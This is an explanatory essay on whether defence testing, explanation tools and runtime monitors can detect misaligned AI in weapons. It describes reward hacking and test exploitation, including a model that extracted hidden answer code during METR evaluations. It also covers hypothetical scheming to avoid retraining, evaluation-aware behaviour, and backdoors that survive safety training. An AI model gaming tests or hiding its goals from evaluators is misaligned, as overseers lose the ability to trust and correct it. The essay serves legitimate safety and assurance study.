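# Whether military weapons testing could detect a misaligned AI system

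## How a system that malfunctions differs from one with the wrong goal

Armed forces test weapons before relying on them. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) puts a new weapon through trials, security checks and a legal review, and keeps monitoring it after troops receive it. This process, generally called assurance, developed in response to unreliable equipment, accidents and enemy tampering.

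When a weapon uses machine learning, its behavior comes from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system scores well on examples or simulated missions, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in every situation. The system may therefore be highly skilled but have a goal that nobody chose. Researchers call this misalignment, and it is an open question whether a process designed to find broken weapons would detect it.

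In a capability failure, a system tries to do the intended thing and fails because of a bug, a weak sensor, poor training or broken hardware. In a goal failure, or misalignment, a system competently pursues an objective other than the one its developers or users intended. "Goal" here describes only how a system behaves. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behavior as consistent with a goal if an observer can describe it as doing that task well in that setting. They make no claim about desires or about a goal stored inside the network.

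One of their experiments shows both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know at the start, and during training an expert bot often led the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered skillfully around every obstacle and followed that bot, collecting repeated penalties even though it could observe its own past rewards. It scored far below zero, while an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

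A military example is a drone that flies above a supply convoy and intercepts hostile drones. Its users want the vehicles and crews to arrive unharmed. If low sun washes out the camera's image and the drone misses an attacker, that is a capability failure, and a better camera or more training footage shot at dusk will help.

### Routes to a wrong goal

The first route is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (*Specification gaming*, 2020) define as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When it arises in training by reward, people also call it reward hacking. In one of their examples, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Similarly, if the convoy drone's developers reward it for each hostile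 drone it destroys, it can raise its score by letting an enemy scout report the convoy's position. More attackers will then come for it to destroy, which puts the crews in more danger. Human graders do not necessarily prevent this. In another example, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the people watching thought it had grasped it.

Now suppose the developers repair the reward and give points only for vehicles and crews that arrive unharmed. Every simulated run lasts ten minutes, with attackers in the air throughout, so "guard the convoy" and "hunt drones" call for the same flying and both earn full marks. On a real four-hour escort, the drone shoots down the attackers in the first 15 minutes, then leaves the convoy unguarded to look for more. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on a correct objective learns a different one that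 matched it during training but departs from it in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that such a system keeps its skills in the new setting. The paper is the source of a much-cited example, a game agent that ran to the end of the level whether or not the coin it was trained to collect was there.

The escort story closely follows an experiment by Shah and colleagues. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. They trained one version on runs of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on runs of 200. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and collected fewer apples as a result, even though shields themselves had never earned it points. A version trained on runs of 100 steps, long enough to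 include some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on runs of 200.

Scheming means pursuing a misaligned goal while deliberately hiding the goal or the abilities that serve it. A small flight-control network cannot recognize that it is being tested, so to scheme, the convoy drone would need a system with much broader knowledge on board, such as a language model that plans the defense. That planner might keep the drone in formation throughout the trials because breaking formation would prompt the engineers to retrain the planner. Researchers have seen related deception in staged experiments with current models. However, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cautions that no study has shown that a deployed model holds a lasting objective incompatible with human control.

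People can also plant a wrong goal on purpose. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden function in a chip or a trained model that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. Someone in the supply chain might alter the drone's network so that it ignores any aircraft with a certain pattern on its wings but otherwise defends the convoy well. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, describes language models that Anthropic researchers backdoored as an experiment. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the backdoors survived further safety training. The working paper distinguishes tampering from misalignment because misalignment can emerge from training with no enemy involved. An investigator can look for who planted a trojan and how it got into the system, but nobody planted the hunting drone's goal.

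### When two systems earn the same score

The detection problem has an exact form. Let $T$ be the set of situations the testers try, where a situation includes everything that has happened so far in the run. Let $a_I(x)$ be the action that the intended objective recommends in situation $x$, and $a_L(x)$ the action that the learned objective recommends. Suppose that

$$a_I(x) = a_L(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } T.$$

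Any test score depends only on the situations tried and the actions observed in them. The two systems act identically in those situations, so they get identical scores, whether the testers use a hit rate, a count of lost trucks or the judgment of a panel of colonels.

More runs do not help either. Write $I$ for the hypothesis that the drone learned the intended objective, $L$ for the hypothesis that it learned the other one, and $D$ for the test data. Bayes' rule gives

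$$\frac{P(L \mid D)}{P(I \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid L)}{P(D \mid I)} \cdot \frac{P(L)}{P(I)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(I)},$$

because the data are equally probable under both. Ten thousand further sorties inside $T$ will pin down the drone's hit rate very precisely and leave these odds where they started.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a more general version, in which behavior may be random and the two hypotheses need only produce the same probability distribution over what evaluators can see. The paper also allows for evaluation awareness, meaning that a system's behavior depends on some signal correlated with being tested. Testers who add the right situation to $T$ may then still not see what the system would do in real use, because it acts differently when signs of a test are present. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this by fine-tuning a small language model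 to comply when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and to diverge when the prompt only implied it. Because the model was deliberately trained to behave this way, the demonstration is not evidence of how often training produces such behavior by accident.

The theorem is close to a tautology, since its conclusion follows almost directly from the premise that the two objectives agree throughout $T$. Whether they agree there depends on the tests, which testers can change. A single run in which the attackers leave early would expose the hunting drone, but it is hard to choose that run without already knowing what the drone learned. Testers also can't rely on finding it by chance. If the objectives differ in one run out of a thousand, 300 independent runs will miss the difference with probability $0.999^{300}$, or about 74 percent, and if the test range never produces such a run, the probability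 is 1. Santos-Grueiro grants that behavioral tests find violations and put bounds on behavior within the conditions tried. The proof also covers only evidence from behavior, so it doesn't apply to an examiner who can study the network's internal workings or the record of its training.

### Three differences from ordinary unreliability

The CNAS working paper lists three ways in which misalignment is worse than unreliability. One is that more capability can worsen the outcome. If a targeting system has learned to target the wrong things, an upgrade makes it better at finding wrong targets. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this can happen in a system that plans with two components, one predicting what will happen and one rating the results. Better prediction normally means fewer blunders, but if the ratings are biased, it means more competent planning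 toward the wrong end. Krakovna and colleagues similarly note that when rewards are flawed, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would never reach. For the convoy drone, a longer-lasting battery means that it strays further from the trucks. A weapons program's natural response to a disappointing trial, buying more performance, can therefore make the problem worse. More capability doesn't always lead to worse behavior, however. CNAS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic followed some badly behaved models with more capable ones that misbehaved less.

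The fault can also stay hidden during development, for the reason given in symbols above. But I would not treat this as a sharp distinction, because capability failures can stay hidden too.

Both wrong goals and capability failures can stay hidden during development, so this does not sharply separate them. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a target recognizer that performs well in clear weather but poorly in fog. Testers know about fog and can test for it, but they have no comparable list of the objectives a network might have learned by accident.

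The last difference is that a misaligned system's errors can compound. An unreliable system may correct its mistakes, while a misaligned one may keep moving in the wrong direction and is more likely to resist correction. In the working paper's example, an imperfect logistics algorithm wastes some resources, but a misaligned one may create a systematic vulnerability by consistently optimizing for the wrong thing. CNAS supports this claim with reasoning, not measurements, and the best available measurements partly contradict it.

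They come from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who gave language models the same task many times over, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The paper predicts that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

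That is a reason to doubt that errors from a wrong goal will always add up, but it has limits. The models date from 2025, and the tasks had clear right answers, which left little room for a misspecified objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the training objective is badly specified, the bias this causes would come to dominate as models improve. Bias in their sense can also arise without a wrong goal. For example, a camera that the sun blinds every evening produces a very consistent error.

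### Cases that fit badly

Suppose a drone has a written rule to attack any aircraft that comes within two kilometers of a convoy and does not answer the identification signal. A friendly medical helicopter with a dead transponder flies in, and the drone shoots it down. Every component worked, and no network learned anything unintended. Shah and colleagues borrow a scheme that separates the ideal objective (what the designers want), the design objective (the blueprint they build from) and the revealed objective (what best describes the behavior). The convoy drone shot down the helicopter because its design objective did not match the ideal objective. The hunting drone's fault is a mismatch between its design objective and its revealed objective. Both are goal failures under the broad definition, but a tester who compares behavior only with the written rule will pass the convoy drone every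 time. To find its fault, the tester has to compare its behavior with the mission.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw the boundary elsewhere in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They reserve "misalignment" for a system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They call harm that the system did not foresee a "mistake", and expect standard safety engineering, including testing, to reduce mistakes drastically. The helicopter case would be a mistake, but the hunting drone could be either, because they count even an instinctive bias left over from training as "knowing". Their division makes sense for choosing remedies, because a system that does not know it is doing wrong has no reason to hide it, and broader testing can expose the fault. It is less useful to a tester, who cannot observe what a system knows and may find no fault in either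 kind.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that in real settings the wrong goal may often lead to a capability failure. If the hunting drone flies out of radio range and crashes, the accident board will find a lost link and may well order a stronger radio. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a system as capable of a task if engineers can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with training from scratch. Under that definition, engineers could test the drone by briefly retraining it on runs in which the attackers leave. If it soon stays with the trucks, it already had the skill and its objective was wrong.

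Sometimes it is unclear how a system came to have the wrong goal. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. It may have learned "give an informative answer" from innocent questions and applied it to a harmful one, which would be misgeneralization. Or the human graders, whose instructions put helpfulness first, may have rewarded answers like that, in which case the feedback was at fault. The output is the same either way, so only the training record could show which explanation is right. A military buyer who receives a finished network without that record cannot tell which repair to ask for.

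### The assurance process in order

The Pentagon often rates new technology by its Technology Readiness Level, which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operation). Browne and Bailey, of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, argue that this scale misses much of what matters for AI, and they propose alignment as a separate gate. A loitering munition, for instance, would have to respect no-strike zones without "creatively" seeking targets elsewhere. They suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing shows no violation of set constraints. The hunting drone would pass this gate too, unless the tests included a quiet stretch of road.

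The steps in the process overlap in practice, and security and legal work often begins early. In outline they run as follows.

1. Requirement. A military service writes down what the weapon must do and how well, such as the share of attacking drones it must stop.
2. Developmental test. During design, the program office and its contractors look for faults and check the system against its written specification.
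3. Security checks. Specialists look for vulnerabilities and tampering, including trojans in chips, software and trained networks.
4. Operational test. Independent military testers give the weapon to typical users in realistic conditions and judge whether it works for its mission. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees this work and reports to the Secretary and to Congress.
5. Legal review. Lawyers examine whether the weapon and its intended use comply with the law of war.
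6. Fielding. Units receive the weapon, along with training and rules for its use.
7. Monitoring. Operators and program staff track how it behaves in service, and restrict it, repair it or switch it off if it goes wrong.

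## Writing the requirement, and what body counts taught about gamed measures

Testers judge a weapon against its written requirement, so whatever the requirement measures becomes the working definition of success. The people who write it start with a military aim, such as getting supply convoys through an area where the enemy flies attack drones. They choose a task that serves the aim (shooting the drones down), then something testers can record (the share of attackers stopped), and finally a number. For its most important measures, the Pentagon normally sets a threshold, which is the lowest value it will accept, and a more ambitious value it hopes for. A drone that defends convoys might have a threshold of 90 percent.

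The aim concerned trucks and crews, and neither appears in that requirement. Suppose one drone meets 100 attackers and stops 90. A second drone lets enemy scouts report the convoy's position, which draws 300 attackers, and it stops 285. The second drone scores 95 percent to the first one's 90, yet 15 attackers reach the convoy instead of 10. The requirement could be "crews arrive unharmed", but testers cannot fire at real crews, and on a real road the result would depend heavily on luck and on the enemy. A contractor also needs to know what to build and when the work is finished. For these reasons, the requirement has to use some proxy.

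The danger is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A proxy tracks the aim as long as people raise it by pursuing the aim. Once rewards depend on the proxy, people and learning algorithms search for other ways to raise it, which is how specification gaming arises.

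### Why the Army counted bodies

The guerrilla war in South Vietnam had few front lines or captured cities by which to judge progress, so the US military relied on statistics. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, encouraged this, although Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, doubts that the military would have counted much less without him. Washington never permitted large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos, so the US command in Saigon hoped to win largely by attrition. A book review in Small Wars Journal traces the body count to McNamara's "crossover point", at which US forces would be killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. To know whether they had reached it, commanders had to estimate enemy losses, mostly from bodies that soldiers counted after a fight. For every 100 known dead, the command added 28 (35 by 1967) for fighters who would later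 die of their wounds or never fight again.

Counting the dead made some sense as a rough guide to attrition. But the command also judged officers by the count, and a low one hurt their chances of promotion. Some officers invented figures, and others counted civilians who had died in the crossfire. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led US forces in the 1991 Gulf War and had commanded a battalion in Vietnam, recalled callers on the radio telling him to make up a number if he didn't have one. The obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) includes an exchange in which a colonel remarks that the Viet Cong are getting harder to find, and the general replies that brigade commanders are not, implying that the colonel could be replaced.

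In 1974 Kinnard, who had served in Vietnam himself, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands there between 1965 and 1972. According to Jones (2026), 64 percent completed it, or about 111 people. Of these, 61 percent said the body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio (enemy dead per American dead) a misleading way to estimate progress. Even if every general who didn't reply had thought the counts accurate, 39 percent of those he asked would still have called them often inflated. The survey can't show how large the inflation was, and the generals were looking back on a war that had gone badly. Kinnard later told a newspaper that the 61 percent had said "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than Jones's wording.

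The overall total may still have been about right. Many fighters died of disease or under bombardment where nobody could count them, and Moïse thinks these deaths at least roughly balanced the false claims. The total might serve for a guess about enemy manpower, but the command could not use it to judge which units or tactics were working.

A measure can also mislead when every report is true. Moïse describes how, in 1964, American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved to waters crowded with fishing boats, where they could search more of them, and spent less time where they were more likely to find guerrillas.

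### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 through May 1969 the Army's 9th Infantry Division fought across the densely populated Mekong Delta, with support from helicopter gunships and bombers. Turse (2008), in *A My Lai a Month*, reports that the operation claimed 10,899 enemy dead for 267 American lives, and that the division captured 748 weapons. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins* likewise gives nearly 11,000 enemy casualties and almost 750 weapons, though it takes both figures from the same US command. They yield two ratios:

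$$\frac{10{,}899 \text{ claimed kills}}{267 \text{ American dead}} \approx 41, \qquad \frac{10{,}899 \text{ claimed kills}}{748 \text{ captured weapons}} \approx 14.6.$$

By the first ratio the division was superb. The historical US average was about 10, and a history of the war on Bookmate has the division's ratio rising from 24 in the first month to 68 in March and 134 in April (Turse gives 76 for March). The division looked much worse by the second ratio. David Hackworth, who commanded one of its battalions, later wrote that no division in Vietnam captured fewer weapons for each enemy it claimed to have killed.

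Captured weapons were harder to invent because soldiers had to hand them in. Moïse says that figures for captured weapons were already much more reliable than figures for enemy casualties in the early 1960s. In 1970 a soldier who signed himself "Concerned Sergeant" wrote to General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, and described how units explained having no weapons to hand in. They reported that gunfire had destroyed the weapons or that the weapons had fallen into a canal, even in the dry season, when many canals were empty.

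The mismatch could have meant that units had invented deaths, killed civilians, or killed guerrillas who carried no weapons. The US command gave the last explanation when *Newsweek* asked in 1971, adding that many of the deaths had occurred at night and from helicopters. Two of the magazine's reporters, Kevin Buckley and Alex Shimkin, had already gone to the Delta to investigate, after Shimkin noticed the ratio in the command's documents. Their sources assured them that the guerrillas had plenty of arms. Records from one provincial hospital showed that US firepower had wounded 76 percent of the 1,882 war-injured civilians treated there during the operation. One American official estimated that as many as 5,000 civilians had died. A 1972 Army Inspector General report, quoted in HistoryNet's *Praising ‘Unparalled’ Pioneers of Tactical Innovation*, found "a fairly solid case" that civilian casualties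 may have reached several thousand.

Another clue came from inside the division. Major Edwin Deagle analyzed its statistics and found that his own battalion, one of ten infantry battalions, had captured 40 percent of the weapons, six times the average for the other nine. Differences in terrain or the enemy could explain some of that gap, but it is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of guns among the guerrillas.

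Invented bodies are the easier problem for a tester, because an honest recount would expose them. A recount would not expose a dead farmer whom soldiers had recorded as a guerrilla, since the body is real. The sergeant wrote that he knew of no direct order to shoot civilians, but that the pressure for a high count had the same result. This resembles specification gaming, except that many of the people involved knew what the count was supposed to measure.

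The division's commander, Julian Ewell, and his chief of staff, Ira Hunt, denied an obsession with body count, and Hunt said in 2006 that he found it unbelievable that soldiers would kill civilians to raise the count. In the preface to *Sharpening the Combat Edge*, Ewell and Hunt (1974) wrote that their analytic methods seemed to have produced sizable gains in performance and efficiency, but admitted that in many cases they could not determine exactly what had made the operations go so well.

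### Why people who knew did not act

Many officers knew about the problem, but they could usually report it only to people who wanted high body counts. Deagle warned Ewell that the division would end up killing a lot of civilians, and its artillery commander argued with Ewell about firing on a village. In April 1969 Ewell received the largest US combat command in the world.

Officers also had their careers to consider. One general in Kinnard's survey, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief". Some senior officers rejected the measure. General Frederick Weyand told an interviewer that he neither knew nor much cared what his division's body count was, according to HistoryNet. His indifference may have protected his division from the pressure, but the measure remained in force everywhere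 else.

The sergeant's letter got further than most complaints. The Army's acting general counsel found it sincere and asked a respected veteran to review it, who thought the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every casualty as an enemy, would be "practically irresistible". The Secretary of the Army discussed the allegations with the top commander in Vietnam, but neither opened an investigation. In September 1971 Army investigators tentatively identified the writer. The Army dropped the matter after a civilian official advised that it could legitimately discount anonymous letters. The sergeant had kept his complaint inside the Army because he feared publicity would get the Army into more trouble. *Newsweek* held Buckley and Shimkin's article on civilian deaths for months and cut it from about 4,700 words to 1,800. Buckley said an editor told him that another such story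 would be a gratuitous attack on the Nixon administration.

More statistics would not have solved this. The command in Saigon already collected over 180 metrics, according to an article in War on the Rocks, which argues that the worst distortions of the body count arose in the field, where officers relied on it too heavily. But Moïse shows that headquarters could distort figures too. In 1967 its intelligence chief told his officers that headquarters would not accept an estimate of enemy strength higher than the one the press already had. When the Tet Offensive began at the end of January 1968, the official count of North Vietnamese regulars in the South was 55,744. By July the command admitted that the January figure should have been 93,501.

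*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) documents false reporting in more routine Army business, where requirements could be impossible to meet. It cites a 2002 tally in which company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Admitting failure was rarely an option, so officers reported that they had complied. One captain described squads whose "smartest dude" took an online course nine times so that all nine members had certificates. Another reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, though he knew they would break down if he had to move them. Pentagon staff officers said they knew the data were wrong, and some had submitted bad data themselves. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". Their evidence comes from discussions with scores of officers, not a random sample, so it doesn't show how common each practice was.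 Still, if a program office sets a threshold that no design can meet, it should expect someone to report that a design has met it.

### What a tester can use

The most useful second measure is one that does not rise when somebody games the first. For the convoy drone, testers could record how many attackers each convoy drew and how many trucks were damaged, alongside the share of attackers stopped. Those counts would expose the drone that lets scouts report the convoy's position. Cross-checks work against gamed scores and false reports, but not against the hunting drone, whose wrong goal shows only in conditions the testers haven't tried. They also become less reliable once rewards depend on them. If the Army had promoted officers for captured weapons, units would have had a reason to inflate that number too.

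Wong and Gerras recommend sampling and auditing for minor matters instead of relying on an officer's signature. For a weapon, that could mean having observers from outside the program office choose which runs to inspect and examine the raw recordings. They should look hardest at results nobody can explain. A kill ratio that rises from 24 to 134 in a few months may reflect better tactics, but the observers should still check what the helicopters are shooting at.

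AI evaluators now face a similar scoring problem. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains, this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model exploited the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

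| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a buyer had required a horizon of 50 hours, the model would have failed under the first scoring rule and passed under the other two. METR considers none of the figures robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. A requirement for such a system must therefore specify in advance how testers will score a success that breaks the rules, and even then it covers only the cheating they detect.

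METR is an outside observer, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. It says that telling whether a model has fewer faults or just hides them better would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a test of the finished model does not provide.

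## What DARPA's explanation and assurance programs delivered

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon, has run two programs that tried to learn more about trained systems than test scores can show. Explainable AI (XAI) looked for ways to tell users why a system had reached a decision. Assured Autonomy worked mostly on showing that a system would behave safely, including by checking it while it ran, rather than on explaining its decisions.

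### Explaining a decision

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the program's managers and evaluator, reports that DARPA planned XAI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The program aimed to help the people who use an AI system, such as an intelligence analyst who receives its recommendations or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Eleven teams built explanation techniques, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation.

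Some teams tried to build models that a specialist could inspect directly, and others modified deep networks to produce explanations along with their answers. A third approach was to vary a network's inputs, without examining its internals, and fit a simpler model that roughly reproduced its behavior. The explanations included saliency maps, which color the parts of an image that most affected the answer. One team selected training examples that would best teach a user how a classifier decides, and another produced state machines, diagrams of an agent's modes and what moves it from one to the next.

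When an attacker appears, a saliency map for the convoy drone will probably highlight the attacker whether the drone has learned to guard trucks or to hunt drones, since it has to see the attacker in both cases. The map explains only that one action, not what the drone will do when no attacker is in view. A state machine could be more useful. If the diagram covered quiet periods, an engineer might notice an arrow from "no attacker in view" to "search farther away".

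About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, and the rest worked alone, many through online platforms. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the program's last manager, lists the main findings. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially in unusual cases, though the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. In one study, radiologists given selected examples predicted a classifier's answers about collapsed lungs better than they predicted the condition itself.

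That last result is encouraging for a tester, who also wants to predict what a system will do. But DARPA dropped its plan to test every technique on common problems and let the teams work in many domains, so the studies don't show which technique is best. Gunning and colleagues conclude that there is no universal solution and that researchers still lack well-established measures of whether an explanation works.

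Turek describes an XAI tool from Carnegie Mellon University that helped people identify classifiers with backdoors by generating altered images that approximated the trigger. As of September 2020, people using the tool did better than automated systems alone, but they knew from the start that they were looking for a backdoor.

### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted spurious cues, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. In a set of hand X-rays used for judging bone age, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child before puberty. They also used stripes and a blurred background as cues, and included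 knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

They then checked that each network depended on its cue. They took images that the network had placed in another class, added the cue, and counted how often the answer switched to the class associated with the cue. A network counted as dependent if its answer switched more than 85 percent of the time. A normal network had to switch less than 10 percent of the time for every cue.

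The team tried three kinds of explanation. Saliency maps and similar methods score each part of an image. Concept activation measures how strongly a concept named by the user, such as a clinical sign, affects the answer. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced that answer.

The maps were fairly good at finding the tag when an image contained it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But the maps also tended to mark the tag in normal networks that did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag does not prove that a network depends on it. All the map methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

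To test whether the methods would reveal a cue the user didn't suspect, the researchers used images without the tag and compared maps from networks that depended on it with maps from normal networks. If the maps look alike, nothing will alert the user. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail this test, but their numbers are less clear-cut. One method scored 0.75, close to high similarity. The other three scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so their maps did differ. But a real program usually has one network, and an inspector would have no clean copy to compare it with. For concept activation, a statistical test could not distinguish the two kinds of network unless someone had included the tag among the concepts. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the cue is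 unknown, and argues that some may be effective.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for classifiers that depended on a planted cue:

| Explanation shown | Users not told of possible cues | Users told of possible cues |
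|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made unwarned users more cautious, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a purchase. Training-point ranking also lowered the median for normal classifiers to 3, so it may have made people more doubtful in general. Users clearly rejected the faulty classifier only when they had both a warning and a tool that tested the cue the warning named.

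A wrong goal is probably harder to find this way than a hospital tag. A map can highlight the tag because it is in the picture, but no group of pixels corresponds to "hunt drones instead of guarding trucks". The experiments covered only image classifiers and a few methods, so they don't show what newer techniques can find inside language models.

### Checking a claim while the system runs

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Engineers usually write the case before the system enters service, based on assumptions about where and how people will use the system. Those assumptions can fail when a learning system meets new conditions. Researchers in Assured Autonomy therefore developed a dynamic assurance case, in which software recalculates confidence in some claims during a mission and people revise the written argument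 between missions.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) applied this to an uncrewed aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the nose wheel's distance from the centerline and the aircraft's heading error. A conventional controller then steers. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 meters of the centerline.

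The network's own estimate cannot establish this claim, because the estimate may be wrong. A separate statistical model therefore assigns probabilities to the aircraft's possible positions, using the current image, the network's recent estimates, the aircraft's earlier position and a flag for unfamiliar images. It also forecasts about two seconds ahead, a period based on how quickly the aircraft could leave the runway after crossing the 2-meter line. If $d$ is the true distance from the centerline, the rule is

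$$P(|d| \ge 2\text{ m}) \ge 0.3 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the claim no longer holds.}$$

The software turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop. The engineers chose 30 percent by judgment, as a compromise between running off the runway and stopping too often.

The flag for unfamiliar images matters because a network will produce an estimate for any picture, even one of conditions it has never seen, such as fog. Asaadi, Denney and Pai describe one way to build a monitor that raises this flag in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023, first presented in 2019). They trained a second model on 600 examples from clear and overcast conditions at noon to predict the size of the network's error and how uncertain that prediction was. Uncertainty was noticeably higher in fog and at 6 p.m., as they had hoped, but it was also high for the first 350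 or so images of an ordinary run at noon in clear weather, possibly because they had sampled too few examples. The monitor also relies on features that the camera network extracts, so it may miss the difference between two very different scenes if the network represents them in the same way.

In simulation, the statistical model often detected deviations that the network missed. Asaadi and colleagues trained a network in clear weather and tested it under an overcast sky at 12:15 p.m. When the aircraft was more than 2 meters off course, the network's estimate showed this 1 percent of the time, while the statistical model detected it 99 percent of the time. The statistical model also raised false alarms, rejecting the claim that the aircraft was within bounds in 20 percent of the cases where the claim was true.

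DARPA then supported a trial on a small real aircraft with Boeing and several research teams. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the system steered around an obstacle and stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera. The announcement gives no error rates. Collins Aerospace ran a related demonstration with a simulated defect in the learned component, and a monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Other teams tested their tools on an Army off-road vehicle and an undersea vehicle. The program manager said in January 2020 that important work remained before any of this was ready for real-world use.

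### What a written property can bound

A runtime monitor can stop dangerous behavior without anyone knowing its cause. If the taxiing network had learned to steer toward the grass, the monitor could stop the aircraft just as it would if the sun had blinded the camera. Unlike testing alone, it can also act in situations that testers never thought to try.

Its protection extends only as far as the properties that engineers wrote down. Let $S$ be the set of runs in which every written property holds, and let $h(r)$ be the harm done in run $r$. Even a perfect monitor, paired with a perfect response, guarantees only that the harm will not exceed

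$$\max_{r \in S} h(r).$$

Adding a property removes runs from $S$, so it can lower this limit, but the system can still pursue any goal it has learned as long as its runs stay in $S$. For example, the taxiing claim doesn't cover obstacles, which Asaadi and colleagues treated as a separate safety property. An aircraft that stayed on the centerline and hit a fuel truck would satisfy the claim, so the live trial needed its own obstacle detector.

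Engineers could require the convoy drone to stay within one kilometer of the lead truck. That rule would catch the hunting drone as soon as it strayed too far, whatever the reason. It would not catch the drone that lets scouts report the convoy's position to attract more targets, because that drone stays close to the trucks. To catch that one, engineers would have to anticipate the behavior and write another rule about scouts. It is also harder to choose what the drone should do when it breaks a rule. An aircraft can stop on a runway, but a drone that shuts down during an attack leaves the crews undefended.

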